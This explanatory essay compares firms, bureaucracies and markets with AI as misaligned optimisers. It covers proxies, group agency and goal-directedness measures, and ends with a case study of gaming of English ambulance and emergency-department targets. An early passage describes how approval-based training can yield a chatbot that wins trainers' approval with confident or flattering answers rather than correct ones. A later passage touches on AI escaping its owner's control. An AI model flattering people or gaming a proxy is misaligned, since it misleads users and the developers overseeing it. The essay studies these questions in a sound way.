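# Human Institutions as Misaligned Optimisers, and What the Comparison Tells Us About AI

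## What the comparison between institutions and AI claims

Firms, government departments and professional bodies exist to do a job for somebody, and they often end up doing something else. AI safety researchers worry about a similar failure in software, where people build a system for one purpose and it pursues another. Since about 2010, a number of writers have compared the two. Some hold that a large company already is a kind of artificial intelligence, made of people and rules instead of circuits, while others hold only that companies and AI go wrong in similar ways. Some writers see the record of companies and bureaucracies as a reason to fear powerful AI, and others see it as a reason to worry less.

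### A school, a chatbot and some terms

Imagine a school that a local education authority pays to teach children. The authority is the school's *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an agent, organisation or AI system should act. It cannot observe every classroom, so it judges the school by test scores. The scores are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. At first, scores and learning rise together, because children who learn more score better. But the school can also raise its scores without improving learning, by drilling old papers, dropping subjects that no test covers, or persuading weak pupils to stay at home on test day.

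Such a school is no longer *aligned* with the authority. Being aligned means pursuing what a particular principal wants, so the same school may be perfectly aligned with a head teacher whose bonus depends on the scores.

Suppose the authority notices and changes the test format. If the school shifts its drilling to the new format within a term and the scores recover, it is behaving as an *optimiser*, a system that reliably pushes the world towards some outcomes and adjusts when obstructed. An optimiser need not think, but a *goal-directed agent* must also have states that work as beliefs and as goals, and act on the two together. Whether an organisation, as distinct from the people in it, can meet that standard depends on further conditions.

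The same terms apply to a chatbot, which is built on a language model, a statistical system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a later stage of training, described by the political scientist Henry Farrell in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), human or automated trainers "reward" the model for appropriate responses. The developer is the principal and wants true and useful answers, but the training responds to the trainers' approval, which is a proxy. Trainers reward correct answers, but they may also reward confident or flattering ones, and they cannot check everything. Training can therefore produce a model that is better at winning approval than at being right, although nobody at the company wanted that.

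### Three claims that can come apart

People who compare institutions with AI usually make three claims at once. The first is that institutions are goal-directed systems whose goals differ from those of their principals. The second is that institutions deceive the people who rely on them. The third is that these features of institutions tell us something about AI.

The claim about deception needs a definition that covers groups and software. *Misleading* means causing someone to hold a false belief, with or without intent. *Deception* is misleading that occurs because the false belief serves the misleading system's goal. The school's rising scores mislead the authority regardless of what anyone intended. They are deception only if the drilling persists because the authority's false belief keeps the school funded.

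Any of these claims can hold without the others. A hospital can openly drift from its purpose, without deceiving the minister who funds it. A department can mislead a minister out of confusion rather than in pursuit of a goal. Every company could be misaligned and deceptive for reasons specific to humans, such as career concerns, loyalty and fear of the boss, and we would then learn nothing about AI from them. The idea's proponents don't all accept every claim either, and two of the best known deny that institutions have goals at all.

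### Where the idea comes from

People usually credit Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), with the idea that an organisation that uses human beings as parts works as a machine. He is sometimes credited with the stronger claim that corporations were already early artificial intelligences, as in a comment in the Hacker News thread *Superintelligence*, but that is a modern reader's interpretation.

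The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the modern version of the comparison in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. He argued that the "Singularity", the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours and transforms everything, had already happened. It was the industrial revolution, and it was over by the end of 1918. Among its products he counted the market system and modern bureaucracy, which he described as inhuman networks of information processing with an implacable drive to expand. He preferred "drive" to "agenda" or "purpose", which he thought too anthropomorphic for networks that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". This comes close to calling them optimisers while denying that they are goal-directed agents.

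Two science-fiction writers popularised the comparison in December 2017. One was Charles Stross, who argued in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their arrival to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British statute let anyone register a company for a fee. Stross separated a company's overt goal, such as making beer or selling life insurance, from an implicit goal that all companies share, which is to bring in revenue. He explained the shared goal by *selection*, in which some organisations survive and others do not, producing a pattern that nobody need have intended. A company that makes no money goes bust or a larger one buys it. Most companies earn their revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but some manipulate their surroundings to bring in money regardless. Stross's example was car makers lobbying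 for laws that favour the car.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that, to pick more strawberries, destroys civilisation and turns the planet into strawberry fields. Chiang asks how a machine could be clever enough to do that but never consider whether it was a good idea. He calls this missing capacity insight, and argues that we already live among machines that lack it, namely corporations. The people who run them presumably have insight, he adds, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

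Farrell and Shalizi published *Behold the AI shoggoth* in *The Economist* in June 2023. The title refers to a meme that depicts a language model as a shoggoth, a formless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, behind a friendly mask. In a longer version of the argument, Farrell describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as shoggoths too, because each condenses more knowledge than any mind could hold. A car-battery maker, for example, needs to know the price of lithium but not how it is mined. Prices, administrative categories and opinion polls are all lossy summaries, as is a language model's summary of human text. But Farrell argues that none of these systems is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf. He and Shalizi made the same point with two colleagues in *Science*, where *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025)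 calls talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi wrote in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that neither the older systems nor current AI has anything one could reasonably call intentionality.

There are two different comparisons here. Stross and Chiang say that institutions and AI both pursue a narrow goal, while Farrell and Shalizi say that both compress information. The disagreement matters less for risk than it may seem, because a system with no intentions can still push reliably in one direction and adjust when people get in its way. Shalizi's "implacable drive" describes something of that sort. Even if neither a market nor a model has a mind, how much damage either can do remains an open question.

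### Four uses

Some people use the comparison as a warning that, since we already fail to control systems of this kind, we should expect trouble with stronger ones. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) points out that companies have human executives and boards "in the loop", but that these people often fail to restrain the company. He blames stock options, which give the overseers the same reward as the company they oversee. He cites Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for its opioid OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that an AI might understand human values perfectly well and do nothing about them. He compares this to Facebook. Everyone who works there knows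 that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

O'Reilly's cases, however, mostly show firms serving shareholders at the public's expense, so the firms are misaligned with the public rather than with their owners. The comparable AI system obeys its owner and harms everybody else. A system that defies its owner is a different danger, and it would need different examples, such as companies that escape their shareholders' control or agencies that escape their ministers' control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) widen the warning by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and they say the potential for this has existed for a long time.

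Farrell uses the comparison to reassure. He writes that people who properly understand markets and bureaucracies stop worrying about the Singularity, since machine learning will not rise up against us "any more (or any less)" than those systems already have. The words in brackets limit the reassurance to revolt and exclude harm, because Farrell also thinks the older systems are monstrous in some respects. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, makes the most careful version of the reassuring case in her corporation argument, which is that the standard case for AI catastrophe, if sound, would also apply to corporations.

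Others look to institutions for remedies. O'Reilly would require developers to register powerful models, as founders register companies, and to submit to regular disclosure and audits under something like accounting standards. He also wants models to balance several goals instead of maximising one. This is somewhat awkward because he takes these measures from the same corporate governance whose failures he warns about. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), by the philosopher Travis LaCroix and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues that the economics of contracts can help AI safety, and that the success of machine learning is in turn a reason to regulate companies by broad principles, which human judges interpret, rather than by precise rules, which leave loopholes.

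Chiang himself uses the comparison to redirect concern from future AI to present companies. He worries far more about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligent machine. He accepts that the fears of AI are probably genuine, but he thinks technologists imagine a ruthless machine because they run ruthless firms. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) attributes the same explanation to Stross.

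Alexander replies to Chiang that diagnosing the motives behind a fear cannot settle whether the danger is real. He also disputes the history, since the worry came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up. A commenter under his post pointed out that if companies are dangerous for the reasons people give for fearing AI, that hardly shows that AI is safe. Chiang's case for attending to powerful companies now can stand without any view of AI, but his dismissal of the AI risk does not follow from it.

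### What makes an analogy strong

An argument by analogy uses a source domain, where we know the facts, to draw a conclusion about a target domain, where we do not. LaCroix and Bengio describe the standard form, which they take from philosophers including John Maynard Keynes, Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha. The two domains share some features, *P*, and the source has a further feature, *Q*. From this we conclude that the target plausibly has something like *Q* as well, despite the known differences between the domains.

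Two of Bartha's guidelines for judging such arguments matter most here. The shared features should bear causally on the conclusion, and no known difference should cancel their effect. The argument from the school to the chatbot does well on the first guideline, because in both cases a principal who cannot observe the real aim rewards a proxy, and this causes the proxy and the aim to diverge. An argument from mere resemblance does badly. In Alexander's example, people call the Pentagon budget a black hole, but astronomers learn nothing about black holes from it. He contrasts this with fusion power plants, which would share a mechanism with stars, though nobody would conclude from this that fusion power is impossible.

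LaCroix and Bengio offer one such mechanism. In it, a company chooses an action *x* to maximise profit *R(x)*, subject to legal limits *g(x)* ≤ 0. If profit and limits are all linear and the problem has a finite best value, some best choice lies at a corner of the permitted region, right up against the limits. For example, a factory that earns money on every tonne it makes, under a law that caps output at 100 tonnes, will make exactly 100. A small mistake in the law then causes harm, because the company is already at the limit. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that maximises a reward under fixed rules. To check whether real companies behave this way, LaCroix and Bengio ask whether a firm could earn more if a given law disappeared, and they take corporate lobbying as strong evidence that it could. They concede that the result is not general. In non-linear problems, the best choice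 can lie well inside the limits.

They are less thorough about differences. They call their analogy strong while admitting that they have listed no differences, which leaves the argument incomplete by Bartha's guidelines. They do report work that suggests one, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who liken a badly specified reward to an incomplete employment contract. No contract covers every contingency, but law and culture fill the gaps, so a cleaner knows not to throw out the family photographs although no clause forbids it. An AI system has that background only to the extent that its training supplies it. Where it is missing, AI is harder to control than a company, which strengthens the warning and weakens the reassurance. Stross's word "slow" suggests another difference that would make AI harder to control. If societies have coped with corporations partly because laws had decades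 to catch up, they would not have that advantage with a faster system.

Another of Bartha's guidelines is that a weaker conclusion is easier to support. A few clear cases can support the warning that having humans nominally in charge does not guarantee alignment with the public. The history of companies is far from enough to support either a prediction that misaligned AI will end in catastrophe or an assurance that it will not, because no company has yet had the powers that worry people about AI.

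## When an organisation counts as a goal-directed agent

Farrell and Shalizi deny that bureaucracies and markets have intentions, but the philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), thinks that firms, courts, universities and states can have them. He suggests that such bodies are a special case of artificial intelligence, running on social instead of electronic hardware. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes his account, which builds on joint work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, as the most systematic recent one. If List is right, a misaligned company is a real example of a misaligned goal-directed agent. Otherwise, any similarity between companies and AI systems must come from something else, perhaps the incentives that shape both.

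### Three conditions and an argument from science

List sets three conditions for a goal-directed agent, whether animal, machine or committee: states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. In a small bank, for example, credit files record what the bank believes about borrowers, targets record the returns it wants, and the loan committee can grant or refuse loans based on both. A change in either the files or the targets changes the lending, even if the other stays the same.

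These conditions are easy to meet. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts that one can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them, since it registers the temperature, holds a target and switches the heating to close the gap. He places agents on a spectrum from the very basic to the extremely complex. We therefore learn little about a bank's powers by showing that it is an agent. How much of the world the bank keeps track of and how many ways it can find around an obstacle matter more for the comparison with AI.

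But perhaps the bank has no goals, and we only talk as if it did. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might be shorthand for what its managers intend. List's argument that it is more than shorthand has two premises:

1. Social scientists cannot make sense of what certain organisations do without ascribing agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. Physicists believe in gravity on the same grounds.

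It follows that we have a provisional reason to believe that these organisations are agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from economics and international relations. The theory of the firm treats a company as a rational maximiser of expected profit, and international relations theorists modelled the Cold War as a two-player game. These models show that ascribing agency is useful, but not that it is indispensable. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis by treating governments as rational actors, then by organisational routines, and then by bargaining among officials. It is hard to explain on the rational-actor model why the Soviet Union shipped its missiles in secret but left the launch sites uncamouflaged. Routine explains this better, because the crews built the sites as they did at home, where nobody camouflaged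 them. So the first premise can be true of only some of an organisation's behaviour.

The second premise has a different weakness. Scientists also rely on things they know do not exist, such as frictionless surfaces and infinitely large populations. We may need to talk about a company's goals only because nobody could follow what its ten thousand employees do. List calls the justification provisional because special reasons for doubt can still defeat it. His argument is best read as shifting the burden of proof to the sceptic, who must explain the same behaviour equally well without mentioning the group's goals.

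### Testing by interpretation

Taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting its behaviour from them. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an agent. A volcano fails this test because we can predict it better from physical causes. A bank seems to pass, because someone who knows that it wants safe returns and has just discovered a borrower's fraud can predict that it will try to get its money back, without knowing who works there.

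For List, successful prediction is only good evidence that a system has the states his definition requires. A system that looks purposeful but has no internal record of a goal can still be an agent by Dennett's test, whereas List's definition requires somebody to find the states. These states may be easier to find in an organisation than in a brain, because people write them down in forecasts, budgets and minutes. But a written goal counts only if it affects what the organisation does. A commitment to small businesses in a bank's annual report, for example, does not count if the bank lends to none of them.

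### The voting paradox

A football crowd leaving a stadium is predictable too, but each fan's wish to get home is enough to explain it. List also excludes workers on strike and people carrying a sofa downstairs together, because their individual intentions explain what they do, even when those intentions are shared. Pettit uses a voting paradox to distinguish group agents from mere collections of people.

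Suppose the bank's loan committee has three members, and its rule is to lend if and only if the firm is solvent and the project is sound.

| | Is the firm solvent? | Is the project sound? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority voting can make the committee's views inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. In separate two-to-one votes, the committee holds that the firm is solvent, that the project is sound and that the committee should not lend, which contradicts its rule to lend when the first two conditions are met. Legal scholars were the first to notice this problem, in courts with several judges, and called it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that it will arise for any group that avows purposes.

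The committee could vote only on the loan and refuse it. But then it would have no agreed reason to give the applicant, since a majority thinks the firm is solvent and a majority thinks the project is sound. Or it could vote on the two premises and apply the rule to the results, in which case it would lend although two of its three members are against lending. In a court case in List, voting on the premises leads to a verdict that every judge rejects. A defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of three judges says yes to two of these questions and no to the third, but each says no to a different one. All three therefore think the defendant is not liable, yet a majority says yes to every question, so a court that reasons from its majority answers finds him liable.

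The problem extends beyond majority rule. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit considered methods that accept any consistent set of views from each member, count all members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, based only on members' views of that proposition. They proved that no such method always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views on questions connected like these. The table shows why. "Solvent", "sound" and "do not lend" have two supporters each. If two supporters are enough for the group to accept a proposition, the committee accepts all three and breaks its rule. If two are not enough, it must accept the opposite of each, so it lends to an insolvent firm for an unsound project.

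To stay consistent, a group must therefore give up some responsiveness to its members' views. When the committee votes on the premises, its view of the loan depends on members' views about solvency and soundness, and no longer on their views about the loan. Pettit argues that groups with purposes are bound to do something like this, by imposing the discipline of reason on the group as a whole and not just on each member. If a bank told one applicant what it requires and then ignored this when the next one arrived, nobody could rely on what it says. Pettit (2023) later distinguished five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of members, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

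The paradox is a strong argument against the idea that a group's view on a question merely sums up its members' views on that question. This will matter for deception, since a group can sincerely follow its procedures and assert something that no member believes. But the paradox does not show that the group has a mind. The committee's decision still follows entirely from the members' votes and the rule, and a spreadsheet could apply the rule just as consistently. List's definition also requires a goal, which consistency does not supply.

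Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents form. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by committing to reason collectively, but making that commitment looks like the act of a group agent that already exists. The puzzle seems less serious for companies, because one founder can write the rules and hire people to follow them without any group having to commit to anything beforehand.

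### Coalitions and garbage cans

Researchers who study organisations from the inside often describe them as much messier than the loan committee, which had a fixed rule and three members who followed it.

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), start from the view that only individuals, not groups, have goals. They describe a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things and bargain over them. The bargaining produces a loose set of constraints instead of a single ranking of outcomes, and much of the conflict remains unresolved. Firms cope with this conflict partly by attending to one goal at a time. A firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers may do first one and then the other, without deciding which matters more. Spare resources also help, because nobody has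 to compare the coalition's demands closely while there is enough to go round.

Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen went further in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They described organisations such as universities, where goals are vague, members barely understand how the place works, and people drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing arrive more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to coincide. A dean who has wanted a computing centre for years might get one because a gift has to be spent by June and somebody has just complained about the teaching. In their computer simulations, organisations made most decisions either before any problem had become attached to the choice or after the problems had moved elsewhere, so those decisions solved no problems.

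List accepts that members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its direction, and even engage in continuing power struggles. He argues that this doesn't count against the group's agency as long as a social scientist still needs to ascribe agency to it to explain its overall behaviour. This is a reply to the view that a group agent's members must agree, but not to Cohen, March and Olsen, who doubt that the overall behaviour is coherent enough for a goal to explain it. That is an empirical question, and a bank's lending could easily be coherent enough even if its choice of a new headquarters is not. Whether companies are coherent enough to be dangerous is a separate question.

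Individualists object on other grounds. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that to ascribe an attitude to a group is to ascribe it indirectly to its members. If we say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most industrial workers are. List concedes that Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no way of making decisions, but denies that he is right about firms. The court that finds a defendant liable against the opinion of every judge is a counterexample to Quinton's simple account. A more careful individualist can also cite the judges' views on the other questions, the procedure they follow and their reasons for following it, which together probably account for everything the court does.

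Even so, the members' personal aims can be the wrong explanation for practical purposes. Suppose the bank replaces everyone on its loan committee, and the new members, whose aims are quite different, keep lending to the same kinds of firm. Anyone who explained the lending by the old members' aims would have expected it to change. The files, targets and rules that survived the turnover explain more, and a regulator would have to alter them to change the lending.

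### Goals, selection and side effects

Behaviour can be coherent without coming from a goal. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon every car still moving is on that road, and an observer might think the drivers had planned well. Similarly, the firms that survive can look like profit maximisers even if none of them tried to maximise anything. This weakens List's evidence from economics, because if selection explains why the theory of the firm predicts well, the theory's success does not show that firms have beliefs and goals.

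We can tell selection from agency by looking at what happens when circumstances change. Suppose the petrol stations are about to move to another road. Drivers who know this and want to reach their destination switch roads in time. Drivers who picked a road at random carry on until they run out of petrol, and the pattern shifts only because other drivers happened to be on the right road. Similarly, a bank that reads a forecast of a housing crash and stops lending to builders is acting on a belief. If the banks ignore the forecast and those with the most building loans fail, the remaining banks will also have few building loans, even though no bank decided to reduce them.

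Selection and agency can also work together. Suppose a magazine publisher tests different web pages for cancelling a subscription and always keeps the one that loses the fewest subscribers. After fifty rounds, the page is hard to navigate, though nobody designed it to be. Selection among pages produced this result, but the publisher selected for retention because it wanted to keep its subscribers.

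Other regular effects serve no goal, and no process selects for them. A paper mill, for example, warms the river below it. If somebody cools the water, the mill carries on as before, because nothing in it depends on a warm river. But if the government taxes its paper, the mill's owners look for another way to make money, so the mill optimises for money and not for warm water.

Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician, coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", which erases this distinction if taken literally. Beer wanted people to stop judging systems by their official aims, and he saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. This is sensible advice about a school that never teaches anybody to read. But Scott Alexander objected in a 2025 post, *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, that the slogan implies a cancer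 hospital's purpose is to cure only some of its patients, even though it would cure the others if it could.

A better rule is to infer a system's goal from what it works to restore after a disturbance. Under this rule, we would have grounds for saying that a prison service aims to keep its prisons full if it lobbied for longer sentences whenever crime fell, but not merely because its prisons were full.

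### Formal measures

AI researchers have tried to quantify Dennett's test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Its simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based model has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while random guessing has ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69. Because the method allows for every level of competence, an agent that pursues its goal imperfectly can still get a positive score.

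The same arithmetic would give 0.19 to a bank that picks the more profitable of two loans eight times out of ten. Some of the measure's other properties also make sense for organisations. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. It scores less for achieving something easy, because success is then weaker evidence that it was trying.

A more awkward theorem is that a system which affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Suppose a health ministry can affect patients only through the number of clinics it funds. The measure can never rate the ministry as more directed at health than at clinics, even if every official cares only about health. This is a serious gap, because the worry about institutions is often that they have come to pursue the proxy, and here the measure can't show that they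 haven't.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits that are worse for organisations than for software. One cannot compute the score from observation alone, because it requires running different policies in the same environment, and nobody can rerun a ministry's last ten years. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst chooses to consider. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which restates Beer's slogan mathematically. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which experiments on behaviour can identify a goal, including full observability, freedom to intervene and an agent that pursues its goal optimally. Cyert and March's firm does not meet the last condition, because it attends to its goals one at a time.

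Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness is an objective property. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes only how well a model fits a system. They show that the mathematics soon becomes intractable when two mice react to each other's moves, and a large organisation contains thousands of people reacting to one another. They also doubt that looking inside a system helps. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights identified the task no better than chance. This second result carries over poorly to organisations, because their internal workings, unlike a network's weights, include documents that an auditor can read directly, such as bonus schemes.

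Work on groups is at an early stage. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) finds that philosophical accounts generally lack the formal tools to identify a collective agent or predict when one will emerge, and that existing measures of group behaviour don't provide a general criterion either. Even for single AI agents, *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats the intentional stance as increasingly useful but goal and belief as still needing precise definitions. The best available substitute for an experiment on an organisation is probably to observe what it tries to recover after an abrupt change from outside, such as a new law or the loss of a source of income.

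### A firm, a ministry, a scientific field and a market

Of these four, a profit-making firm is the clearest group agent. It keeps accounts, makes forecasts and sets targets, and its managers have the authority to act on them. List remarks that a firm like this may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human being does. When the government announces a tax that will make a product unprofitable, a competent firm drops the product before losing money on it. Selection alone would not explain this. The firm may aim for an acceptable profit rather than the greatest possible one, and some of its decisions may still fit the garbage can model.

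A ministry also keeps records and has the power to act on them. Its goals are harder to identify than a firm's, because they come from statutes, successive ministers and its own professional staff, and it has no single measure like profit to reconcile them. It may be a fairly coherent agent when it runs a pension scheme or defends its budget, but hardly one when it writes a ten-year strategy. Selection explains less about ministries than about firms, since a badly run ministry does not go bankrupt.

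A scientific field has many shared beliefs and perhaps a shared aim, but nobody can make decisions on its behalf. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) sets a less demanding standard for group agency, basing it on the social ties that hold a group together and allowing a group to have a goal that it is not collectively aware of. But the field does not meet List's conditions, because it lacks the capacity to act. Its journals, funding bodies and learned societies can act, and any of them may be a group agent. The field itself is better described as a population shaped by selection, in which methods that lead to publications and jobs spread, whether or not they lead to the truth.

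A market has no procedure for making decisions, and its buyers and sellers want opposite things. When journalists write that the market expects a cut in interest rates, they mean that traders expect one, so Quinton's analysis is about right here. Yet markets often adjust to obstruction. If a government caps the price of bread below the cost of baking it, bread disappears from the shops and some of it is sold elsewhere at a higher price. This makes the market a limited optimiser, which tends to restore trades that both parties want, although nothing in the market represents that outcome as a goal.

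## How an organisation's goals depart from its purpose

Just as a company can serve its shareholders in ways that harm the public, a government department can serve its minister in ways that harm the people it is meant to help. For example, a department that clears its backlog of disability claims by rejecting them may please the minister who promised to clear it, but it fails the claimants.

Some misalignment of this kind is unavoidable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that anyone who tries to serve a whole society has to judge which values to pursue, and that judgement will go against somebody. But organisations also drift from the principals who set them up and pay for them. This can happen because the principal rewards a proxy, because staff come to treat rules as ends, because members pursue their own interests, or because competition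 favours organisations that neglect their purpose.

### Paying for part of the job

Suppose a teacher has 10 hours to divide between preparing pupils for tests (*m*), which the school can measure, and encouraging their curiosity (*u*), which it cannot. The value of the teaching is the square root of *m* × *u*, so an even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. If the school then pays for test results alone, only the hours spent on *m* earn money, so the teacher moves all 10 hours to *m*. Test preparation doubles, but the value of the teaching falls to √(10 × 0) = 0.

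In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a flat wage is best in cases like this, where the two kinds of work compete for the same hours and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Their proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. If our teacher is content to work eight hours for a flat wage and has no preference about how to divide them, the school can ask for four hours of each kind and get a value of 4. With a bonus, the teacher would work two more hours, but the value would fall to zero.

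Most jobs are less extreme. When some unmeasured work continues despite the bonus, the best size for the bonus rises with

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is how much doing more of one kind makes the other more burdensome, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work becomes burdensome as the teacher does more of it. If the two kinds compete for the teacher's energy, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. But if teaching children to read fluently makes it easier to teach them to think, *C*₁₂ is negative, and paying for reading scores helps with both.

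Many firms seem to have learned this lesson. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to hamburger chains, where a franchisee kept at least 90% of sales revenue, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee owns the business and so has a reason to look after its long-term value, which a manager on commission would have a reason to neglect.

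### Ambulances and emergency departments in England

The English health service did the opposite, and researchers have documented the results unusually well. From 2001, the government rated each hospital trust (the public body that runs one or more hospitals) from zero to three stars every year. Ambulance trusts joined in 2002. The ratings drew on about 50 measures, but a few "key targets" mattered most. In the first year, the health secretary called the twelve hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror".

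One target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming.

Ambulance trusts had to respond within eight minutes to 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) counted how many of the roughly 31 English trusts met this standard and two others.

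| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes (key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of other calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) (minor target, dropped in 2004) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This roughly fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, though the effect was milder than in the teacher example. Trusts improved where the ratings rewarded them most. Elsewhere their performance stayed the same or declined, but they did not abandon the less urgent patients.

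Wales set the same target for life-threatening calls but published no rankings, and its ambulances continued to reach fewer than 60% of these patients in time. The Welsh government responded by lowering the target to 65% and then to 60%. Lack of money is unlikely to explain the slow responses, since the Welsh service spent more per head than rural services in England.

Some of the English improvement was false. The health inspectorate found that one ambulance trust had "corrected" times of just over eight minutes to just under, so it examined the records of all the others. In an unaltered record, the number of responses declines unevenly from one minute to the next, with no unusual change at eight minutes. Some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop after it. For these trusts, the inspectors used the counts between seven and eight minutes to predict how many calls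 should fall between eight and nine, and compared this with the actual number. In most of the cases that they judged significant, the difference was larger than chance would explain. They concluded that about a third of trusts had altered times. One trust had a spike at every minute, but only because its staff had been rounding times.

The inspectors estimated that even the most blatant corrections raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, against total gains of up to 20%. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings produced substantial real improvement. But the estimate covers only one method of cheating. Trusts also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A controller who downgrades a call because the ambulance was late leaves no spike. The inspectorate found hard evidence of such reclassification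 only once. A later audit, prompted by whistle-blowers, found that six of 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, in some cases by changing a call's category afterwards.

Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving emergency departments within four hours, but in an independent survey only 77% of patients recalled leaving that quickly. Faulty memories may account for part of the gap. Hospitals also had ways to meet the target without treating people faster in general. Some left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Others drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring. To meet a related target for finding patients a bed, one trust put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

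Locker and Mason's (2005) *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* found a peak at four hours, although Bevan and Hood note that it was much less dramatic than the ambulance spikes. A peak is also weaker evidence here, because a hospital can produce one honestly by hurrying patients who are about to exceed the limit. National data for 2007–08 also had a large spike, but the target did not force anyone to game it. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* points out that some hospitals treated most patients quickly and had no last-minute rush.

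The worst documented harm came from a target for first outpatient appointments. One hospital met the target at its eye clinic by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Targets may also have harmed doctors' training. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* cites a study in which emergency staff under pressure from the four-hour target referred patients elsewhere for procedures such as complex stitching, and so lost the chance to practise them.

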